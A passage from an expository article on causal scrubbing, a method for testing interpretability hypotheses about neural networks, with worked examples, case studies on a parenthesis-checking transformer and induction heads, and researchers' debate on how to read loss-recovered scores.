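Suppose the hypothesis wrongly says that C doesn't matter, when the network actually answers "true" whenever any of the three numbers exceeds 3. The labels follow the same rule. Let the numbers be independent digits from 0 to 9, and let f be accuracy. In 84% of items, z₁ or z₂ exceeds 3, and the scrubbed network still correctly answers "true". In the other 16%, the right answer depends on z₃, but C has processed an unrelated item, so its output matches the right answer with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Accuracy falls from 100% to about 92%. The test detects the error, but the drop is small because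 C determines the answer in only 16% of items.

The algorithm can only draw inputs from the dataset. If a researcher claims that a node stores something very specific, the reference input may be the only item with the required value. The algorithm will then draw it again and test nothing at that node. Redwood Research expects this to happen with real text. Probably only one document on the web has a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular last name at positions 13, 46 and 234. Generating matching items instead of searching for them would remove this limit.

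### A copy of the input for every path

In an ordinary run, A, B and C read the same three numbers. In the scrubbed run they read three different sets, so no single input would produce these activations in the original network. Redwood Research interprets such runs using a treeified model, in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. The example has ten paths, because each of the three numbers passes through A, B and C, and the label goes straight to the output. If all ten copies are the same, the treeified model gives the network's usual output. Replacing an activation amounts to changing the copies of the input upstream of it, so any scrubbed run is equivalent to an ordinary run of the treeified model on ten inputs that may differ.

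Treeification makes more of a difference when the network uses one activation in several places. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) describes a graph in which the input feeds two nodes, here called P and Q, P also feeds Q, and the output reads both. If an experimenter replaces P and Q with activations from two different source inputs, the output no longer depends on the base input, so it can never depend on three inputs. The treeified graph has two copies of P, one for the output and one for Q. The experimenter can take each copy from a different source input and let Q read the base input directly, so that all three inputs affect the output.

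Causal scrubbing can also test a more detailed claim, for example that a head in the first layer matters only because one particular head in the next layer reads its output. To test this, researchers keep the relevant information on that connection and resample the first head's output everywhere else.

Causal scrubbing can take a lot of computing time. The algorithm doesn't build the treeified model explicitly, but it computes a node again for every path that leads to it through the interpretation, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation. This happens easily in transformers because information can pass through each layer or skip it. An interpretation that includes both routes at every layer has 1,024 paths after ten layers and more than a billion after thirty. Unimportant parts take little computation, since the algorithm runs the network on a random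 item and reads off the activation. Jenner and colleagues suggest following only a random sample of the paths, but they don't know whether the test would remain as strict.

### Which random inputs to draw together

In the example run, A took both z₂ and z₃ from the same random item, (6, 4, 0). The algorithm always draws one random item for all the unimportant inputs to a given node and a new one for the next node. If each unimportant input got its own item instead, the result would depend on an arbitrary choice about how to draw the graph. One researcher might represent an unimportant attention layer as a single node, and another might use a node for each of its twelve heads. The first would replace the layer's output with one that occurs on a real input. The second would replace it with a sum of twelve heads' outputs on twelve different inputs, which the rest of the network may never have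 encountered.

Drawing a separate random item for each unimportant part is still a legitimate experiment. It tests the more specific hypothesis that the correlations among those parts don't matter either, and it permits strictly more swaps. Researchers can instead use one random item for everything unimportant in the whole network. They can make the choice explicit by adding nodes to the interpretation that have the same value for every input. All items agree at such a node, so any of them can be drawn, and the parts grouped under one node share a draw.

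With these constant nodes added, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues) defines the method in a second, equivalent way, as a probability distribution over the copies of the input in the treeified model. At every node of the interpretation, the values arriving from the node's parents must have the same joint distribution as when the interpretation runs on single items from the dataset. Causal scrubbing uses the maximum-entropy distribution, the most random one, that meets this constraint.

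Suppose that in the dataset a large first number usually comes with a large second number. A′ and B′ are then usually true together when D′ receives them. Scrubbing preserves this pattern because it picks the items for A and B to match a single item, (2, 9, 1) in the example above. But if an 8 in first place also tended to come with a 9 in second place, scrubbing would destroy that link, since the hypothesis gives it no role. So the hypothesis has to include every correlation that the network relies on, because scrubbing removes the ones it leaves out.

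The proof moves backwards through the tree one node at a time. Once the value of a node's feature is fixed, the algorithm chooses the values that feed into the node independently of everything else in the tree, and independent choices add as much entropy as possible. It follows that the entropy of the scrubbed inputs equals the entropy of the interpretation's output plus the information that each node discards. A feature like "greater than 3" discards most of the information about a number, so the algorithm can resample a lot. If no node discards information, the algorithm has nothing to resample.

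### Rewriting the network's graph

Because G only has to compute the same function as the network, a researcher can rewrite G before the test. If two later parts of the network use an activation for different purposes, the researcher can duplicate its node and give each copy its own feature. If several heads jointly compute one feature, the researcher can merge them into one node so that the scrubbing algorithm replaces them together.

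Rewriting also lets researchers test a claim about a direction in activation space. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activation (3, 1), and the claim is that only the direction (1, 1) carries the feature. The activation is the sum of its projection onto that direction, (2, 2), and a remainder, (1, −1). The researcher makes these two separate nodes, pairs only the projection with the feature, and treats the remainder as unimportant. Suppose the random item drawn for the remainder has activation (6, 0), which splits into (3, 3) and (3, −3). If the projection stays the same, later layers receive (2, 2) + (3, −3) = (5, −1). If the claim is right, the network performs as well with this activation as with (3, 1).

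A similar trick tests a formula for an activation. Requiring exact agreement is awkward for a continuous quantity, because hardly any two inputs have the same value. Redwood Research counts this as a limitation and has experimented with a generalized version that allows swaps between inputs that nearly agree. Another option is to write the activation as a prediction φ(x) plus an error, and claim that only the prediction matters. If a researcher thinks a neuron's activation is twice z₁, the prediction for z₁ = 5 is 10, and if the actual activation is 10.3, the error is 0.3. Scrubbing replaces that error with the error from another item, say −0.2, so later layers receive 9.8, which should not hurt performance. But if the neuron computes z₁², the actual activation is 25. With the error from an item where z₁ = 8, which is 64 − 16 = 48, later layers receive 58, which is closer to the activation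 for z₁ = 8 than to the one for z₁ = 5.

Rewriting also works for neurons that mix unrelated features. For example, a neuron's output (x₁ + x₂)² can be written as x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂. A researcher interested in the two squares can give each its own node and treat the cross term as unexplained interference. Scrubbing then takes the cross term from random items. The average loss stays roughly the same if the interference only adds noise, but changes if another part of the network compensates for it.

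Causal scrubbing lets researchers rewrite a network as any graph that computes the same function, so a hypothesis could pass the test without explaining anything. A researcher could replace the network with a lookup table that gives the same outputs or, if the network is always right, replace its loss with the constant zero. Causal scrubbing checks an interpretation against the graph the researcher supplies, but it can't check whether that graph reflects the steps the network actually takes. Chan and colleagues consider these rewrites one of the biggest theoretical problems with their approach.

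### How the two tests differ

Resampling ablation and interchange intervention are two names for the same operation, as Geiger and colleagues note in their paper on computational explanation. Causal scrubbing and interchange intervention tests differ in which swaps they make and what they compare the result with.

In network A from the previous section, swapping in unit 1 from (4, 5, 6) moved the output from 6 to 12. Causal scrubbing never makes this swap, because the two inputs have different values of x₁ + x₂. It would use an input with the same sum, such as (2, 1, 9), and check that the output is still 6. Causal scrubbing uses the interpretation only to select inputs. It never intervenes on the interpretation or compares its output with the network's, so the two outputs can be of different kinds, such as true or false in the interpretation and a numerical loss in the network.

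On this basis, the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes causal scrubbing as performing fewer interventions than other methods. This is true of the choice of source inputs but misleading about the test as a whole. An interchange intervention typically replaces only the activations aligned with one or a few variables. Causal scrubbing replaces nearly everything in every run, and treeification lets it combine inputs in ways that swaps on the ordinary graph can't.

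Jenner and colleagues show that each test accepts some hypotheses that the other rejects. One of their examples uses the early form of the interchange test, which swapped one variable at a time. The input x is 1, 7 or 18 with equal probability. The network has five identical units that each check whether x lies between 5 and 10, and it outputs "yes" if at least three checks succeed. A researcher wrongly hypothesizes that units 1 and 2 check only that x is at least 5, units 3 and 4 check only that x is at most 10, unit 5 checks both, and the network outputs "yes" if at least four checks succeed.

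The network and the algorithm agree on all three inputs. They also agree after each individual swap, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. In the network, the other four units always outweigh the swapped one. In the algorithm, all five checks succeed for 7, so at least four still succeed after a swap. For 1 and 18, three checks fail, so at least two still fail and the answer remains "no".

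When we scrub the network with 7 as the reference input, the activations of units 1 and 2 can come from 7 or 18, because the hypothesis says these units only detect whether x is at least 5. Units 3 and 4 can take theirs from 7 or 1, and unit 5 only from 7. But the real units output "no" for 1 and 18, so each of the first four votes "yes" half the time. The network needs at least two of those votes in addition to unit 5's, which it gets in 11 of 16 cases. The scrubbed network therefore gets 7 wrong almost a third of the time, which shows that the hypothesis is wrong.

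Swapping two units together also exposes the mismatch between the algorithm and the network. If units 1 and 2 take their values from the input 1 while the network processes 7, the algorithm has three successful checks left and answers "no", but the network has three votes left and answers "yes". So the two tests disagreed because the interchange test swapped one variable at a time. Current versions of that test avoid the disagreement by swapping several variables at once.

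Another disagreement between the two methods is harder to remove. Scrubbing always accepts an interpretation that has a node for every node of the network, each storing everything it receives, because no two different inputs agree on everything and so no swap is allowed. An interchange intervention can reject such an interpretation. In network B, where the output depends only on unit 2, a researcher might claim that unit 1 stores all three digits and that the output is their sum. If the claim were true, swapping in unit 1 from (4, 5, 6) would change the output from 6 to 15, but the output stays at 6.

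The scores also differ in that interchange intervention accuracy checks the outputs one swap at a time, while scrubbing compares two averages over the dataset. If the network's loss is 1 on one item and 3 on another, and scrubbing reverses them, the average is still 2 and the comparison misses the change. Chan and colleagues still prefer averages because matching the whole distribution of losses would require explaining the noise in a network's behaviour, even for an untrained network with random weights that does nothing interesting.

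In their theory of causal abstraction, Geiger and colleagues classify causal scrubbing as an ablation method for testing whether a circuit is enough to produce a behaviour. Such methods normally disturb only the connections outside the circuit, but scrubbing also replaces activations inside it, so it intervenes on every connection in the network. Causal abstraction requires matching interventions on the algorithm with interventions on the network, and scrubbing never intervenes on the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues therefore represent scrubbing with a much simpler high-level model, whose only variables are the input, the output, and a switch that records whether the network has been scrubbed. A perfect result means that the output is as it should be with the switch on, but it doesn't establish that the hypothesized algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

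Their version of the algorithm differs slightly from Redwood Research's because it draws a separate input for every unimportant parent of a node. This permits more swaps, so the same hypothesis could score differently in the two versions.

Jenner and colleagues see the two methods as more closely related, and point out that researchers could mix their components. For example, they could treeify the network and then make swaps that should change the output. The combined test would be stricter than either method alone, but it isn't clear that this is desirable. An explanation may have to be much larger to pass a stricter test, and Jenner and colleagues think it is poorly understood how much the added strictness helps explanations hold up on unfamiliar inputs.

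### Path patching

Researchers often want to know whether information travels along a particular connection before they have a hypothesis about what that information represents. Path patching tests this by changing what one component, the receiver, gets from another, the sender, without changing the sender's effect on the rest of the network. Geiger and colleagues describe it as one interchange intervention nested inside another, because the value inserted into the final run comes from an earlier run that also included a swap.

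Suppose the sender's activation is s, a middle node computes 2s, the receiver adds the sender and the middle node, and the output adds the receiver and the sender. On the base input s is 1, so the middle node is 2, the receiver is 3 and the output is 4. On the source input s is 4. Ordinary activation patching sets the sender to 4, which makes the middle node 8, the receiver 12 and the output 16. To isolate the direct connection between sender and receiver, the experimenter sets the sender to 4, freezes the middle node at 2, and records the receiver's value, 6. The experimenter then reruns the base input, replacing only the receiver's activation with 6. The output is 6 + 1 = 7, up from 4, so the direct connection accounts for 3 of the 12 points that ordinary patching adds to the output.

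In a treeified model, path patching changes the copy of the input on one path and leaves the others alone. Causal scrubbing does something similar, with random source inputs, for every connection that a hypothesis leaves out. Unlike causal scrubbing, a path-patching experiment need not involve any claim about features. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents the technique as a formalism for claims about where in the network a behaviour arises, and as efficient enough to run on real models. Path patching builds on the same logic as activation patching, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) groups the two together, apart from interchange interventions used to test an algorithm.

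Researchers have traced whole circuits by patching the important heads and then working backwards to the heads that feed them. According to *The Same But Different* (2024), which used path patching to compare language models trained in different languages, the technique on its own only identifies important heads.

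## Causal scrubbing on two small transformers and the meaning of its scores

Redwood Research first tried causal scrubbing on two small transformers. One classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, and the other is a language model that has learned to continue phrases from earlier in a text. Researchers already had a plausible explanation of how each one worked. They found through scrubbing that both explanations were incomplete, but had difficulty telling from the scores how incomplete.

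### Loss recovered and the choice of a baseline

A scrubbed loss of 0.5 may be excellent on one task and terrible on another, so Redwood Research converts it into a percentage:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss) × 100%

The score is 100% if scrubbing leaves the loss unchanged and 0% if scrubbing raises it to the baseline. It isn't a true fraction, because it goes below 0% if the scrubbed network does worse than the baseline and above 100% if scrubbing lowers the loss.

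The researcher has to choose the baseline. For the parenthesis network, Redwood shuffled the network's answers among the inputs and measured the loss against the labels. This baseline corresponds to a hypothesis that explains nothing about why the network gives its answers, and so permits swapping any answer for any other. Another option is to give every input the same probabilities, matching how common each answer is. This constant guess has a lower loss, because shuffled answers are often both confident and wrong.

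The two baselines can give very different scores. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for half the inputs, and a network always gives the right answer a probability of 99.9%. The loss on one input is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, measured in nats. After shuffling, half the answers are wrong and have a loss of 6.9 nats each, so the shuffled baseline is about 3.45. A constant guess of 50% has a loss of 0.69. A hypothesis with a scrubbed loss of 0.69 recovers 80% of the loss against the shuffled baseline and nothing against the constant guess. If the network gave the right answer a probability of 99.9999%, the same scrubbed loss would recover 90% against the shuffled baseline, so the score of a useless hypothesis rises with the network's confidence.

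### The parenthesis checker

The network has three layers with two attention heads each, and it reads strings of up to 40 parentheses. Its heads can attend to both earlier and later positions, and it classifies each string at a start marker placed before the first parenthesis. The researchers tested it on randomly generated strings and left out the harder ones in its training data. It performs poorly on those, and a behaviour is easier to explain if the network has it. On the random strings, its accuracy is 99.99% and its loss is 0.0003.

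One way to check whether a string of parentheses is balanced is to read it from right to left and track the depth, adding 1 for every ")" and subtracting 1 for every "(". The string is balanced if the depth ends at 0 (the count test) and never drops below 0 on the way (the horizon test). The string "())" ends at depth 1, so it fails the count test. The string "())(" ends at 0, but its depth is −1 after the first step, so it fails the horizon test.

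The researchers believed that the network does this with proportions. Let pᵢ be the proportion of open parentheses from position i to the end of the string. The count test then becomes p₁ = 0.5, and the horizon test becomes pᵢ ≤ 0.5 at every position. The string "())(" passes the count test because p₁ is 0.5, but fails the horizon test because p₄ is 1.

They also hypothesized which parts of the network perform each step. They number layers and heads from 0, so head 2.1 is the second head of the third layer. Head 0.0 attends about equally to its own position and all later ones, and adds opposite vectors for open and closed parentheses, which gives it pᵢ. The MLPs in the first two layers turn these proportions into yes-or-no results. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy the result of the count test to the start marker. Head 2.1 checks every position for the horizon test and copies that result to the start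 marker too.

The first formal hypothesis covered only the last step. Under it, the researchers could replace the outputs of heads 1.0 and 2.0 with their outputs on any strings that agree with the reference string on the count test, and the output of head 2.1 with its output on any string that agrees on the horizon test. Everything else that feeds directly into the model's classification came from an unrelated string. The loss rose to 0.52, for a loss recovered score of 88%. Most of the increase came from balanced strings, where the loss was 1.31, compared with 0.25 on unbalanced ones.

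This hypothesis is wrong because it leaves out a separate check by heads 1.0 and 2.0, which detect strings that start with ")" and so can't be balanced. The string ")(()" passes the count test, so the hypothesis lets the researchers use its activations when the reference string is balanced, but those activations push the network towards "unbalanced". When the researchers added the requirement that the string starts with "(", the loss on balanced strings fell to 0.65 and the total loss to 0.30, a score of 93%.

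The researchers noted that the 88% score alone did not reveal any problem. Most strings that pass the plain count test also pass the stricter one, so a hypothesis that names the wrong one of two correlated features scores only slightly lower. They suggested running pairs of experiments that differ only in whether one component is scrubbed, to find out which replacements lower the score.

### More detailed explanations score lower

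The 93% hypothesis specifies what three heads contribute at the end, but not how they compute it. The researchers then specified that heads 1.0 and 2.0 depend only on the first parenthesis and on the output of head 0.0 at that position, which should carry the result of the count test. This permits many more replacements, and the score fell to 88%. As a control, they took head 0.0's output from a random string, which treats that output as irrelevant to heads 1.0 and 2.0. The score was still 84%, only four points lower, even though the control discards the central component of this part of the explanation.

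The next version added a formula for head 0.0. The vectors that the head adds for open and closed parentheses, h_open and h_close, point in almost exactly opposite directions (their cosine similarity is −0.995), so the weighted average that the head computes should be close to

φ(p) = (2p − 1)(h_open − h_close) / 2

This is zero when p is 0.5, and its sign depends on whether open or closed parentheses are in the majority. The researchers treated φ(p) as the part that matters and took the remaining error from a random string. The score stayed at 88%, so the error seems to contain little that later layers use. This result doesn't add support for the claim about which proportion head 0.0 computes, because a mistake there would already have lowered the previous score.

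Head 2.1 was harder to explain. The researchers replaced its input at every position with the input from a different string that had the same horizon test result at that position. This recovered 77%, and the loss on balanced strings was 3.61. The score is low partly because this scrubbing test is very strict for a component that detects a failure at any of up to 40 positions. Suppose 2% of the replacement inputs trigger head 2.1's failure signal even though they pass the horizon test. With 40 independent draws, the probability of at least one such input is 55%, and one may be enough to change the model's output from a confident "balanced" to a confident "unbalanced".

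They then looked for what the horizon test gets wrong. Head 0.0 pays some attention to positions before its own, so the proportion it computes is a mixture,

p_adj = b · p_before + (1 − b) · p_after

where p_before is the proportion of open parentheses before the position, p_after is the proportion from the position onwards, and b is a small weight that the researchers estimated from the head's attention. Using p_adj in the horizon test raised the score from 77% to 84%.

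An algorithm that uses p_adj still classifies every string correctly. If a string passes the count test, p_before and p_after average to 0.5 when weighted by the lengths of the two parts. The weight b is smaller than the first part's share of the length, so p_adj lies on the same side of 0.5 as p_after. For example, if the two parts are equally long with proportions 0.4 and 0.6, and b is 0.2, then p_adj is 0.56. For these strings, the horizon test with p_adj therefore fails exactly when the original one does. Strings that fail the count test are unbalanced, so they are classified correctly even if the two versions of the horizon test disagree.

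The researchers also split head 2.1's input at each position into several terms and drew each term from a separate string. This more specific hypothesis should have scored lower than the one that scored 77%, but it scored 84%. Drawing the terms separately dilutes the misleading signals that a single string would carry, and the researchers concluded that the improvement was not legitimate.

The full explanation, which combined the formula for head 0.0 with the adjusted horizon test, recovered 72%. Its loss of 1.22 is almost exactly the sum of the losses of its two halves, 0.53 and 0.68. One known omission is the route from head 1.1 to head 2.0, through which head 1.1 seems to pass on some horizon failures it detects.

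### Worse than a constant guess

Shuffling the network's answers gives a loss of 4.30, and this is the 0% point for all the scores above. Only 26% of the strings are balanced. A constant guess that gives each string a 26% chance of being balanced has a loss of

−(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) ≈ 0.57

On Redwood's scale, this constant guess recovers 87% of the loss without using the string. The table shows the scores when this guess is the 0% point instead.

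| Hypothesis | Loss | Accuracy | Loss recovered, shuffled answers as 0% | Loss recovered, constant guess as 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step, plain count test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% | 9% |
| Last step, count test and first parenthesis | 0.30 | 91% | 93% | 48% |
| Adding how heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their result | 0.55 | 87% | 88% | 4% |
| Adding the formula for head 0.0 | 0.53 | 87% | 88% | 8% |
| Head 2.1 position by position | 0.97 | 85% | 77% | −69% |
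| The same with the adjusted proportion | 0.68 | 88% | 84% | −19% |
| Full explanation | 1.22 | 82% | 72% | −113% |
| Constant guess | 0.57 | 74% | 87% | 0% |

The full explanation does far worse than the constant guess, and an 88% score roughly matches that guess. Only the second hypothesis, which describes just the last step of the computation, clearly beats it.

One of the researchers pointed this out in a comment and conceded that the original write-up should have included the comparison. They still consider the explanation quite meaningful. The network is extremely confident, and scrubbing mixes up its activations without reducing that confidence, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss. The researcher suggests fitting a simple rescaling of the scrubbed network's output to the labels, and predicts that the rescaled output would do much better than a constant guess.

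The accuracies in the table give this reply some support. The scrubbed network is right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". Since its loss is 1.22 and 18% of its answers are wrong, the average loss on a wrong answer is nearly 7 nats, so when the network is wrong it typically gives the correct answer a probability of about one in a thousand. If we keep the network's answers but assign each one a probability of 82%, the loss falls to 0.47. This is modestly better than the constant guess, and a rescaling that also used the strength of each answer might do better.

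Tao Lin, another commenter, replied that he had no objection in principle to numbers worse than a constant guess, but nobody else should be expected to care about them without very extensive justification. I think this is fair. The rescaling argument shows that the explanation captures something about the network, but a reader can't tell how much from the 72% figure.

The constant guess isn't necessarily the right baseline either. The scrubbed network has to reproduce the original network's confidence as well as its answers, so a hypothesis that predicts the answers perfectly but disturbs the confidence slightly could still lose much of its score. The researchers concluded that a score can be judged better or worse than other scores on the same network, but is not obviously good or bad by itself.

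### The standard account of induction heads

The second network is a language model with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. Some heads in its second layer are induction heads. If a text contains "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", such a head helps predict "ley", because "ley" followed "urs" the first time.

An attention head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at every position up to and including it. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's value the head copies to the current position.

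On the standard account, a head in the first layer, the previous-token head, copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of the first "ley" therefore carries the information that the token before it was "urs". When the model reaches the second "urs", the induction head's query matches the key at "ley", and the head copies the value there, which raises the probability of "ley" as the next token. This account makes a separate claim about each of the three vectors:

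- The query comes only from the current token.
- The key comes only from the previous-token head, which always attends to the previous token.
- The value comes only from the token at its own position.

The researchers identified two induction heads and a previous-token head from the tokens they attend to. They tested the account on web text, measuring the loss only at tokens after which repetition tends to help predict the next token. To choose these tokens, they compared two simple predictors. The first used only how often each token follows another in general, and the second also raised the probability of a token that had followed the current one earlier in the text. They kept a token if the second predictor did better after it by some margin. They did not check whether repetition helped in the particular passage, so the test also covers cases where the induction heads should do nothing.

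Each text had one randomly chosen partner text, which supplied the activations for everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. The hypotheses therefore specify which routes through the network carry information. Unlike the parenthesis hypotheses, they do not name features that inputs must share, so they are less complete explanations.

The original loss at these tokens was 0.160. Running the induction heads on the partner text and everything else on the original text raised the loss to 0.213, which the researchers used as the 0% point. The scores therefore measure how much of the induction heads' contribution, 0.053, an explanation accounts for.

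Scrubbing everything except the claimed source recovered 90% for the values, 51% for the queries and 79% for the keys. Scrubbing all three at once recovered 35%. The researchers described the experiment to some people who co-wrote the best-known paper on induction heads and asked them to guess the score. Their guesses were roughly in the right range, so these experts expected the simple account to leave out a lot.

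The score also depends on the baseline, the loss that counts as 0%. The 35% for induction heads corresponds to a loss of about 0.194, and it would have been 96% if the researchers had set the baseline at a loss of 1. The 35% and the 72% for parentheses are on different scales, so the difference doesn't mean that Redwood understood the parenthesis network twice as well.

### Four refinements of the induction account

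The first refinement took into account that first-layer heads often attend to the current token. These heads change the representation of "urs" in a predictable way before it reaches the second layer, and the induction heads presumably adapted to this during training. The refined hypothesis lets the induction heads use what all the first-layer heads copy from the relevant token, but takes the attention patterns from the partner text. This raised the joint score to 62%.

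The second refinement let queries and keys depend on the last three tokens. Induction heads may respond more strongly when several tokens in a row match. In the Dursley example, the model splits the name into "D", "urs" and "ley", so both "D" and "urs" match before the model predicts "ley". The joint score rose to 76%. Of the sets of positions the researchers tried, this was the smallest that captured nearly all of the effect.

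The third refinement came from looking at individual heads. At the word "Democratic", one first-layer head attends to every earlier copy of "Democratic". This has the same effect as attending only to the current token, because all the copies have the same representation in the first layer. But the partner text has its repeated words in other places, so substituting its attention pattern destroys the effect. The researchers stopped scrubbing the three heads that do this, along with the previous-token head. The joint score rose to 91%, but the hypothesis now included very few claims about four of the eight first-layer heads.

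The fourth refinement again made a specific claim about the three copy-finding heads, that they behave as if they attended only to the current token. The researchers split each head's output into what it would be in that case and an error, and took the error from the partner text. They did this for the queries and went back to the second refinement for the keys and values. The joint score was 86%, lower than before, but the hypothesis explains more.

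In an appendix, the researchers added a fifth version that accounts for the previous-token head's exceptions. For example, the model splits a curly apostrophe into two tokens, and at the "ve" in "I've", the head skips the apostrophe and attends to "I". The head also behaves unusually after "a" and "an", and at "to" and full stops. The researchers sorted positions into typical and atypical ones and swapped attention patterns only within each group, which gave a score of 89%.

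The table gives the scores for each version. The last column is the product of the three separate scores.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three at once | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 36% |
| 1: all first-layer heads, borrowed attention patterns | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 63% |
| 2: last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 77% |
| 3: four heads left unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 92% |
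| 4: copy-finding heads attend to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 86% |
| 5: exceptions of the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% | 88% |

In all six versions, the joint score is within about a point of the product of the parts' separate scores. This makes some sense, since an induction head needs a good query, key and value to be useful, so errors in each limit what the others can achieve. Six versions of one explanation of one network don't establish a rule. But if errors do compound like this, an explanation with ten parts that each recover 97% would recover only 74% as a whole, so a long explanation would need very accurate parts to score well.

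The third and fourth refinements also show that a higher score doesn't always mean a better explanation. The easiest way to raise a score is to scrub less. Interpreting a score therefore requires knowing how much the hypothesis leaves unexplained, and Redwood had no agreed way to measure that.

### What a middling score means

A few months after the results came out, Buck Shlegeris wrote that his biggest regret about the research was thinking he knew how to interpret the numbers. He no longer knew whether scores like these meant an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right with some minor factors missing. If the scores had been 95%, he would have been inclined to call the explanations basically correct. Given the actual scores, he thought the explanations should count as partially correct, which raised the question of how useful a partially correct explanation is.

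He thought it plausible that the existing explanations were good enough for making AI systems safe, and also plausible that they were too incomplete to be of any use for it. When the scrubbing experiments began, he took the low scores as a sign of serious problems, but he later became less sure.

His proposed solution was to judge explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the network or telling which of two mechanisms it is using on a given input. The scrubbing score could still guide the search for explanations, in the same way that developers train language models to predict web text but evaluate them on more useful abilities. Researchers could then test what a score means by checking whether explanations that score 90% are more useful than those that score 70%.

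In a later review, Shlegeris was more negative about the whole effort. He considered the method a solid contribution and thought that loss recovered was the most reasonable available measure of how much an explanation explains. But he described the main result as negative for interpretability, because induction heads turned out not to be the simple circuit that many people had claimed. Causal scrubbing had also given mediocre results for a well-known circuit in a language model that completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. These results led Redwood to abandon its interpretability work a few months later, and he was glad it did. He doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network that wasn't a toy. He thought such explanations were infeasible, so he no longer considered measuring faithfulness very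 important.

This last step goes further than the two case studies support. They show that the first explanations people wrote for two small networks were incomplete, and that a few rounds of revision raised the score of one of them from 35% to 86%. They don't show how much the explanations could improve with further revision, or whether larger networks are harder to explain in this sense. Shlegeris's pessimism also rests on his wider experience with the field.

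The same disagreement came up in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a dialogue that included Shlegeris. One opening position was that current work fails to explain much of models' performance, which leaves it far from ambitious success and probably also far from being useful. The participants also discussed whether explanations need to recover something like 99% of the loss.

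In the comments on ryan_greenblatt and colleagues' post, the researcher John Wentworth argued for a high standard. He wants to find small sets of variables that almost completely determine some other part of the network, because researchers can then rule out the influence of everything else. If a set determines only most of the outcome, the rest could depend on anything. He thought 99% was a reasonable everyday threshold, and that researchers who fall short should keep investigating what remains until they reach it.

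Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, thought the bar might be too high. In his experience, reaching 99% with existing methods means including a large fraction of the network in the circuit, so the explanation is no longer simple. He suspected that better methods would not fix this because networks really are messy, whereas Wentworth thought the methods were still primitive. Shah was not convinced that interpretability needs 99% to be useful.

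They disagree partly about what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to establish that a network has no hidden dangerous behaviour needs to know about the last 1% of the loss, since such behaviour may occur rarely and barely affect the average. For someone who wants to find out which part of a network to adjust, an explanation that recovers 80% may be enough. The right loss-recovered threshold therefore depends on the purpose.

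### Later uses of causal scrubbing

Shlegeris gave three reasons why few people had built on causal scrubbing: it is moderately annoying to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and interpretability researchers weren't very focused on checking whether their explanations are faithful. Researchers who expect a poor score have little incentive to run the test or report it, so published scores may be better than those a typical explanation would get.

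Lawrence Chan, another co-author of the method, agreed that its consistently low scores partly explained its limited uptake, but said there had been more follow-up than Shlegeris suggested. Chan had written his own scrubbing code to test the published explanation of how a small transformer does modular addition, and found that the explanation held up quite well. Two other researchers had used tests in the style of causal scrubbing to confirm their solutions to interpretability challenges that involved working out what a small network had learned. Chan thought people had used the method on many toy models with decent success.

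Modular addition is a favourable case because the network is tiny, the task has an exact mathematical structure, and researchers had worked out the algorithm in unusual detail before anyone scrubbed it. The success there suggests that the low scores for induction heads reflect real gaps in the explanation, since an overly strict method would probably have rejected the modular addition account too. But this success gives little reason to expect high scores for language models, where many tasks share the same components and an explanation has to handle exceptions such as the curly apostrophe.

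These reports can't show whether scores have improved over time, because they use different networks, baselines and levels of detail, and Chan gave no percentage for modular addition. A meaningful comparison would need several explanations of the same network, tested on the same data against the same baseline.

Redwood also tried finding explanations automatically by gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks. The researchers penalized explanations for the number of residual stream dimensions they treated as relevant, to counter the trivial solution of declaring the whole network relevant. The explanations also had to hold up when an adversary could add further parts of the network to them, because an explanation may score highly by leaving out something that would have lowered its score.

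## False hypotheses that causal scrubbing accepts

Nobody can look up a trained network's real algorithm to see why an explanation of it scored badly. Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, therefore tested causal scrubbing on small graphs they had written themselves. For each graph, they wrote down the true hypothesis, altered it to make it false, and checked whether the scrubbed loss got worse.

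### A case where the test works

One of their graphs adds four digits by computing x₀ + x₁, then adding x₂, then x₃. They tested 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order of addition. All 24 give the right total, so the outputs alone can't distinguish them, but they assign different values to the intermediate nodes.

The input (4, 9, 6, 1) has a total of 20, and the first node holds 4 + 9 = 13. Under the false hypothesis that this node holds x₀ + x₂, which is 10, scrubbing may replace the node's activation with its activation on (3, 2, 7, 5), where x₀ + x₂ is also 10. But the node holds 3 + 2 = 5 on that input, so the graph returns 5 + 6 + 1 = 12 instead of 20.

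Over 10,000 random draws, the hypothesis with the true order had a mean squared error of 0, and shuffled labels gave 68.2. Swapping the first two digits in the hypothesis didn't raise the loss, since x₁ + x₀ equals x₀ + x₁. Swapping any other two did, and the loss grew with the number of steps the hypothesis got wrong.

This setting is favourable for the test because the graph's output is always correct, so a bad swap can only worsen its performance, and because each claim concerns a node whose value changes if the claim is wrong. Each false hypothesis below passes because one of these conditions fails.

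### Claims that are too coarse

Another graph takes two digits from 1 to 9, computes 1/x₀ and 1/x₁, and returns true if 1/x₀ is smaller. Under the hypothesis, the whole graph is a single node that checks whether x₀ > x₁. The scrubbed loss was 0, compared with 0.49 for shuffled labels.

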